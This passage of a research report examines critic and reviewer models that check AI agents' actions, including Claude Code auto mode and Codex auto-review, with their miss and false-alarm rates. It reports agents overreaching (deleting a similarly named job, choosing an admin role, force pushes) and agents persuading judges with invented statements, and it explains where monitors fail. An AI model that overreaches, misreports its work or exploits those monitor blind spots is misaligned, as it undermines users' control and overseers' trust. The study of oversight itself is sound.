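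A checklist can also mislead when the documentation is right. On API-Bank, a benchmark where the agent usually has to make one correct call during a conversation, the four OpenAI models each scored 0.72 with a single pass and between 0.68 and 0.70 with RubricRefine. LeVine and colleagues call this result flat, but all four scores fell. With the fixed checklist, the scores barely changed.

An analysis covered 62 cases in which the single-pass call was right and RubricRefine's was wrong. In 69% of them, the critic had steered the planner to a different tool. In the most common pattern, with 17 instances, the user wanted to cancel a registration after earlier requests to modify it, and the critic rejected the correct cancellation in favor of another modification. The critic had written its checklist for the whole conversation without information about which step came next.

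### Checking each turn of a longer task

Many agents act over several turns and can learn from each result, which should make checking their actions before execution less valuable. LeVine and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps with 457 functions. The agent had up to eight turns for each of 90 tasks and ran one block of code per turn. RubricRefine checked and revised each block before it ran.

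The first version did worse than the agent without a critic. Later blocks often use variables from earlier ones, and the revisions sometimes renamed or dropped those variables. The critic and planner couldn't see which variables existed, so the revisions caused roughly twice as many failures as they fixed. LeVine and colleagues then gave both a list of the existing variables and had ordinary software reject any revision that used an unknown name.

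With these changes, RubricRefine had a significant lead from the third turn onward. Extra turns helped the agent without a critic because it could react to errors, but it didn't catch up within eight turns. This finding, on a much larger set of tools, supports the explanation for Self-Debug's weaker results.

The experiment counts turns but not computation, so an agent without a critic might have done better if it had used the critic's tokens for more turns. The comparison is therefore most useful when actions are scarce or risky and there is computation to spare for extra model calls.

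### Criticizing a plan written in words

A critic can also examine a plan before the agent writes any code. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first outlines in ordinary language how it will answer a question. A critic running on the same model then checks the outline for errors.

PreFlect's checklist is the same for every task and comes from the agent's own past mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions from two existing datasets. They kept the 32 questions on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and had a language model compare the attempts. After merging similar diagnoses and removing one type that was too specific, they had three common errors:

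- The plan doesn't check an answer against every condition in the question.
- The plan relies on search summaries without opening the pages.
- The plan keeps using a tool or approach that has already failed.

One task was to name the character that an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* played in the last six Harry Potter films. In a failed attempt, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who appeared in only some of the six. In the successful attempts, it checked that the actor appeared in all six and chose Michael Gambon.

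For each new plan, the critic receives the question, the list of tools, a summary of what the agent has done so far, and descriptions and examples of the three errors. Its instructions limit it to the two most serious problems. If it finds any, it rewrites the plan itself, whereas RubricRefine's critic leaves the rewriting to the planner. The agent can request a new plan when it gets stuck, and the critic checks that plan too.

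The main test used the 165 validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The agent had one attempt at each question.

| GAIA questions solved (%) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 46.06 | 50.30 |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70 | 50.91 |
| With Reflexion, which criticizes past attempts | 49.70 | 52.73 |
| With PreFlect | 58.18 | 59.39 |
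| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.30 | not tested |
| PreFlect without replanning | 51.52 | not tested |

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 20 more questions than the agent alone. Without the list of errors, PreFlect scored close to Self-Refine, which agrees with RubricRefine's finding that a critic does better when it is told what to look for. Wang and colleagues also sampled 100 factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. PreFlect raised the number of correct answers from 72 to 83 with GPT-4.1 and from 76 to 81 with Gemini, where Self-Refine also reached 81.

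The drop without replanning suggests that much of the benefit came from criticism during the run, when the agent already knew what had failed. The paper's example fits this. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed, and it spent 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant search results. It then planned to retrieve the banner image from a web archive. Before it acted, the critic drew on those failed steps to point out that the agent's tool for visiting pages couldn't retrieve images, and suggested reading the archived page's source code instead. The text there led the agent to the answer.

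PreFlect raised the cost of running the benchmark with GPT-4.1 by only 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48, because its critic examines a few plans during a run that may take 20 steps. RubricRefine multiplied the token count because it added several model calls to a single one. PreFlect's critic also has less to check because it reads an outline. The outline can show that the agent has chosen an unsuitable tool, but a mistake like "-pool" appears only once the agent writes the call.

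The critic flagged 74% of the plans it reviewed, nearly always for unchecked conditions or poor tool choices. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged plans would have failed, or how many bad plans the critic missed, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown.

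## How often a second model spots an error, and why it misses

A critic can improve an agent's results without being good at telling right actions from wrong ones if a false alarm only leads to another draft, as in RubricRefine. False alarms and misses both do more harm when the critic can block actions. To measure both, researchers need actions they already know to be right or wrong.

### Scoring critics on known errors

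Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, built such a test from pairs of actions. Each pair has a correct action, taken from either a simulated shop's customer service or AppWorld, the set of nine simulated apps, and a wrong action that the simulated system would accept without an error. Half of the wrong actions changed a detail of the request, such as exchanging an item for the wrong variant. Another 30% made changes the user never asked for, and 20% affected another customer's records. The critic judged the two actions in separate calls.

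| | Shop: recall | Shop: false positives | AppWorld: recall | AppWorld: false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 9.7% | 99.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.8% | 16.7% | 99.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.5% | 41.9% | 82.1% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.2% | 6.5% | 70.5% | 34.0% |

The first three models are recent, though no longer the newest, and they missed at most about 5% of the errors. Their false alarm rates varied much more. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged one of 31 correct actions in the shop, but 31% of 200 correct actions on AppWorld. At the AppWorld rates, if 10 of 100 planned actions were wrong, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag 28 of the 90 correct ones.

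Recall means little without the false-positive rate. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), small models judged 400 records of a customer-service agent's work, 300 of them with a planted fault. Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct records.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Another of Mohammadi's judges, Qwen2.5 14B, caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the agent, the judge caught only 6 of its 13 mistakes of this kind. The sample is small, and the same model served as agent and judge, but the difference is large enough to justify caution about the table above.

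*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of labels for real errors. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then tried to reproduce the labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, while pairs of human labellers agreed on 89.1%. It did worse at the more useful task of finding the first wrong step or recognising that there was none, which it did correctly in 65.8% of runs.

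These models had an advantage over a checker that acts before execution, because they read the whole run, including the tools' results. The two that Fan and colleagues analyzed in detail too often labelled wrong and neutral steps as correct, whereas the critics on AppWorld were too strict. Whether a critic is too strict or too lenient therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a developer can't assume that rates from one setting will hold in another.

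### The older case against self-correction

Early studies of models reviewing their own work found that the review often made the results worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and being asked to review its answer may have led the model to choose one of them.

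Other researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right. With this help, GPT-4's math score rose to 97.5%. Stopping there kept the models from changing correct answers, which they could not avoid on their own.

The size of the drop also depended on the wording of the review prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to report any serious problems, one round of review lowered its math score from 91.5% to 88.0%. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, the score fell only to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

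*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that software can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, connected points must have different colors. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. The paper uses "false negative" for a rejected valid answer, so the table converts its figures to this report's terms.

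| | Recall | False positives | Solved in one try | With self-critique | With exact checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph coloring | 93.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4 caught most wrong answers, but on two of the puzzles it also rejected nearly every valid one. The system then kept revising until it ran out of rounds, usually ending with a worse answer. Self-critique helped on Blocksworld, where the false-positive rate was lowest.

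In the last column, the exact checker's feedback to GPT-4 was only whether its answer was right. More detailed feedback raised the Blocksworld score to 87% but made little difference elsewhere. Repeating the original question up to 15 times, until the checker accepted an answer, gave broadly similar results. In these puzzles, most of the benefit came from a reliable verdict rather than from detailed feedback.

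Newer models are better judges, partly because many of them can reason at length before answering. In AgentProcessBench, turning on reasoning raised accuracy at finding the first error from 55.0% to 65.8% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and from 40.7% to 46.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It didn't help GPT-5.2, which scored 58.3% without extended reasoning and 57.5% with it.

Researchers also give critics more specific instructions now. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model check whether each action's conditions hold at that point in the plan. Vague requests can still do harm, as LeVine and colleagues found with free-form self-critique. But the evidence no longer supports the general claim that models can't find errors in a plan, and their false alarms are now often the bigger problem.

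### Missing information

A critic can miss an error for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The critic may lack a necessary fact, share the planner's misconception, or accept the planner's own account of what it did. The error also may not exist until the program runs.

Mohammadi's experiment isolates missing information as a reason a judge misses errors. The agent was supposed to check that a customer was eligible before issuing a refund. If it skipped the check but refunded the right amount, its final reply was the same as after a correct refund. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the two cases apart.

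Even so, Qwen2.5 14B flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the fault, when it read only those two texts. It flagged the matching correct records exactly as often, so it was not telling faulty records from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct records.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the information it received. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was acceptable, it caught 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool. A developer should therefore give the critic the relevant records and tell it what to check in them.

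Missing facts can also cause false alarms. Han and colleagues had critics review two, three, five or eight actions at a time, as if an agent had submitted the whole batch for approval. The last action was always the one they had tested on its own, but the critic no longer saw the results of the actions just before it. With eight actions from the shop, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each rejected every correct sequence.

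To test the explanation, Han and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the missing results from a recorded correct run. Its false-positive rate on eight-action sequences fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. In practice, these results aren't available because the actions haven't run yet. Predicted results barely helped with sequences of that length. All six critics they tested did best with one or two actions at a time.

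Errors were also easier to miss in longer sequences. In sequences of eight actions, Qwen2.5 14B caught every error in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth.

This makes it harder to have a critic approve a whole code plan before its first line runs. RubricRefine's critics still improved complete programs without seeing any results, but those programs depended mostly on documented tools, while an action in the shop often depends on what an earlier lookup returned.

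### The same misconception

A critic can have all the facts and still make the planner's mistake, such as taking "release date" to mean the premiere.

Suppose a planner errs on 10% of its actions and a critic misses 20% of errors in general. If the critic also misses 20% of this planner's errors, 2% of all actions will be errors that the critic misses. If it misses 60% of this planner's errors, that figure rises to 6%. A benchmark of planted errors may give a good estimate of the 20% rate but no information about the 60% rate.

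Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

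The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate. For example, a critic might answer each question itself and flag any disagreement with the planner. If it is also wrong on 40% of the questions the planner got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it misses 24% of the planner's errors.

More recent tests on other subjects also found large overlaps between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

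Adding more critics may therefore help less than it would if their errors were independent. If two critics each missed 20% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both. But a majority vote of 15 models on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct answer loses the vote when too few models give it. Asking the same model repeatedly has a similar limit. Mohammadi took three verdicts per record from Qwen2.5 14B. The majority missed 42 invented claims, and all three verdicts were wrong on 32 of them.

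Shared mistakes also make judges lenient. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade, without an answer key, the answers 39 models gave to exam questions. They measured how alike two models were by how much more often they agreed than two independent models of the same accuracy would. This adjustment is needed because even independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions.

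Judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Some of the higher grades were deserved, since a model that resembles a capable judge is likely to be capable too. But after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B graded its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher, with 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

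A model can show this leniency without recognizing or preferring its own work. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It will also mark a better model's correct answer as wrong if it would have got the question wrong itself.

All of this evidence comes from questions and forecasts. A critic of tool calls may share fewer of the planner's errors, because it can compare a call with the documentation instead of relying on its training. But in the one cross-provider test by LeVine and colleagues, replacing the critic with another company's model made almost no difference. A different model is still worth trying, as long as the developer measures how many of the planner's errors it misses. A more dependable approach is to get evidence from outside both models, such as by looking something up in a database, running an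 exact check, or asking the user which date they want.

### Persuasion by the planner

A planner often explains its actions, and a critic may accept the explanation without checking it. The sources have less direct evidence for this than for the other causes. The closest is another fault from Mohammadi, in which the agent issued a correct refund but ended with an invented statement to the customer. In one case it wrote, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no record mentioned a subscription. Qwen2.5 14B went through all six steps and reported, with 92% confidence, that the agent had followed the procedure.

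The judge caught one of the four invented statements, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. It discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 misses, so it rarely missed a statement because it had overlooked the reply. In 11 of the misses, it mentioned the invented statement and accepted it.

It helps to tell the critic what counts as evidence. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct their checking models to treat user messages and tool outputs as true, and the agent's own statements as unverified unless a user message or tool output supports them. Under that rule, the claim that the subscription was cancelled would need a tool output to support it. Another option, covered in the next section, is to hide the agent's explanations from the critic.

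### Errors visible only at run time

Some errors arise only after the critic has read the plan, such as the unsupported birthplaces that OPAL's extraction tool entered. Of the 1,490 test cases in *CRITICTOOL*, 174 contain errors that came from the tools' environment rather than the model. That share reflects how the benchmark was built, so it isn't an estimate of how common such errors are.

To solve this problem, something has to check the values as the program produces them, or the state of the system afterwards. A better critic isn't enough, and ordinary software may do these checks better than a model. *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, compares a model that judges finished tasks from screenshots with programs that read the application's data directly. The model sees only part of a terminal's output and has to infer the rest, so it can mistake a nearly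 correct result for success.

### Training a critic

Better information and instructions may still leave a critic with poor judgment, and Saeidi and colleagues tried to improve it through training. They sort wrong actions into three types. A hallucination uses a value that neither the user nor a tool supplied, a domain violation breaks one of the company's rules, and a wrong tool call uses a tool that doesn't suit the current step. They produced the training data as follows:

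1. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 retail customer-service tasks five times each, giving 2,500 recorded runs.
2. For each action in a run, one model selected the relevant company rules and another listed the suitable tools.
3. Three more models each checked the action for one of the three types of failure.
4. A final model combined their findings into an explanation and a verdict. An action counted as valid only if it passed all three checks.

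Saeidi and colleagues then trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to produce the same explanations and verdicts. During use, the critic reads each action before it runs and returns its objections to the agent, which can revise the action.

The trained critics raised far fewer false alarms than a prompted GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 46.8% of all the actions it judged and rightly passed 24.0%, so its false-positive rate was about 66%. The same calculation gives about 18% and 15% for the two trained critics. Saeidi and colleagues report that all three critics detected faulty actions at comparable rates. They don't specify who decided which actions were correct. If it was the same panel of models that labelled the training data, the trained critics had an advantage.

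The effect on the agent was less clear. The table shows Qwen3-32B's reliability, measured as how often it would succeed four times in a row on the same task, with no critic and with each of two critics.

| Four successes in a row | Tasks | No critic | GPT-4.1 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail | 114 | 8.2% | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| Airline | 50 | 15.2% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Telecom | 18 | 16.7% | 5.5% | 16.7% |
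| Telehealth | 20 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the four | | 11.5% | 6.0% | 15.9% |

Using GPT-4.1 as a critic made the agent considerably worse on average, which Saeidi and colleagues attribute to needless revisions. A critic's independence from the planner doesn't help if its judgment is poor. GPT-4.1 comes from a different company than the agent's model, whereas the trained critic came from the same Qwen3 family as the agent.

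The trained critic's average gain comes almost entirely from the 20 telehealth tasks. On those tasks, switching the agent from a text format for actions to standard tool calls also raised its score, to 35.0%, without a critic. On airline tasks, the trained critic lowered reliability, and the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 31.7% to 31.8%.

The 8B critic has a higher reported average, 19.5%, but that figure is doubtful. The paper lists identical scores in all four domains whether this critic is paired with Qwen3-32B or with a much smaller trained agent. Two different agents would be very unlikely to match on every score, so one set is probably a copying error.

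Saeidi and colleagues also used the critic to train agents. They reran the 500 retail tasks with the critic checking each action, then trained small agents on the successful runs. The 4B agent's rate of four successes in a row on retail tasks rose from 6.1% to 16.5%. Training on successful runs without a critic raised it only to 12.2%, so the critic seems to have helped. On airline tasks, however, the same agent's rate fell from 24.0% to 12.0%. The rate for the agent trained without a critic fell to 8.0%, which suggests that the narrow retail training caused the drop.

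Training can't give a critic facts it won't have in use. The labelling panel had access to the correct plan for each task, and Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that the right label often can't be determined without such information. A critic trained on those labels has to guess in these cases, however well it judges the others.

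## Reviewers that approve or block actions in deployed agents

The critics in the last two sections mostly judge whether an action is correct. Commercial coding agents and browsers tend to use a second model for a narrower check of whether an action could do serious harm and, if so, whether the user authorized it. The Captain America program would probably pass such a review because it does what the user asked for, although badly, but a command that deletes a colleague's files should not pass even if it is written correctly.

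Users rarely list what is off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent and its reviewer have to infer it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets the limit at the user's "effective mandate", meaning whatever a reasonable user would think they had agreed to.

### Why products moved away from approval prompts

Until 2026, a person usually decided whether an agent's action could run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted users for approval before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

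Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of the prompts to approve commands. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a plan gives users more to disagree with, but a gap that large suggests that many people clicked through the prompts by habit.

Others avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules for shell commands. Many of these rules approve anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice approves almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that begins with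 "python". An automated reviewer therefore often replaces hasty approval or no approval.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through up to three steps:

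1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can block a command, approve it, or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any approval rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. A separate model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

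Anthropic exempts project edits from review because reviewing them would slow down routine coding and version control lets the user inspect and undo them later. The exemption doesn't cover files that hold the repository's internal state or the agent's own settings.

The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, even if the agent uses another model. It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this filter and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer reads the same material again with an instruction to reason before it decides. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

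The reviewer is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script. It should also treat a chain of commands as a single action.

### How the reviewer decides what the user authorized

The reviewer applies a list of rules written in plain language. In the current version, Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard and soft ones. The built-in hard rule stops the agent from sending private data to outside destinations, and nothing the user writes in the conversation can override it. Soft rules block destructive actions that a user might want, such as a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository.

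To clear a soft rule, the user has to name the action and its target. A request to clean up the repository doesn't authorize a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. By default, that approval covers one action. The reviewer should also enforce the user's restrictions. If the user writes "don't push", it should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces before the reviewer is involved.

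One of Anthropic's examples shows why related actions need this much care. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The action served the user's goal, but the job could have belonged to someone else, so auto mode is designed to block it. In another case, auto mode caught an agent choosing a role with full administrative control when an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data.

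### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the decision, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

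Nobody is available to answer in an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached either limit. It now leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work over a few false alarms, but a run that keeps attempting dangerous actions no longer stops at those limits.

Claude Code still asks a person in a few cases. The user can write a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands. Claude Code also prompts in the terminal when it recognizes that a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, and it denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

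### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was certainly its own. The judge described in the previous section accepted invented statements of this kind.

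Tool results are removed mainly to protect the reviewer from prompt injection, since hostile instructions usually arrive in a web page or a file. The reviewer can often judge an action without seeing those results. For example, if the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the action is outside the user's request whether or not a web page suggested it.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't trace where a value came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the reviewer sees the same command either way.

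Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. When the reviewer was given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

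Since March, Anthropic has added back a few facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks the repository and shows the reviewer whether there is any such work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Ordinary software supplies these facts, so they fill some of the gaps without relying on the agent's account or giving it a chance to persuade the reviewer.

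### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Acceptable calls wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allowed some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged, adding roughly five misses on the 52 real cases.

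The 17% figure is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and that range assumes the 52 were a random sample of overreaching actions. Anthropic instead collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may catch more often or less often.

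In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

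The problem is much worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, the scope or the risk unclear. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held similarly named jobs for other tickets and other people. A fixed rule determined which jobs the request covered, and a model judged each action against that rule. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

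The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. Those 115 include 51 edits to project files, which skip review by design. The reviewer examined the other 91 overreaching actions and missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it examined.

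Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Removing the tool results may have contributed to the misses, since information about who owns a job often appears only there. Users can help by naming the target, because a reviewer that compares actions with the user's words has little basis for a decision when those words could mean several things.

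### People compared with auto mode

A reviewer with a 17% miss rate is far from perfect, but it may still be better than a person who approves nearly everything. Anthropic tested how people handle approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

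The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode didn't block. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943.

Fatigue explains part of the testers' result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even the early rate was low, and fatigue probably doesn't explain that.

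Anthropic was testing its own product, and the paid testers were not working on their own projects. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, and so read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side rejected in this study. The gap is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result, but 13.6% shouldn't be taken as the rate for developers in general.

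Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

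These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged one mode more readily than the other. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may do riskier work. The grading model could have made mistakes. The result agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

People do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its instructions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. For a second group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and passed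 the rest to the participants. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The first group blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. Several differences could explain the gap: the prompts described each action in plain words instead of code, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants saw examples often.

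The second group's result is the most relevant to automated review. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, referred all seven overreaching actions to people for approval, along with three that the task required. Every failure in this group therefore came from a person who saw the action and approved it. Some people may have approved an action because they wanted its result. For instance, 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 30% let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Yan counts both as overreach because the assigned task included neither.

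Standing rules didn't help, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions.

A design that sends doubtful actions to a person depends on how well that person decides. Auto mode avoids this by first giving the agent a chance to find another approach. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it conceded in its March report that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

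### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in approved folders and run commands locally, but it can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything beyond these limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 approval prompts.

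OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, it reads a shortened record that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It is not given the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. This reviewer might therefore be able to confirm that job abc123 came from a list of the user's own jobs, but it is also more exposed to the agent's explanations and to hostile text in the tool results.

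After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by other means. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI measured Auto-review at launch, when it ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting:

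| Test | Result |
|---|---:|
| Requests from internal use that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overreach denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied | 99.3% |
| Runs from a hard monitoring benchmark with at least one denial | 96.1% |

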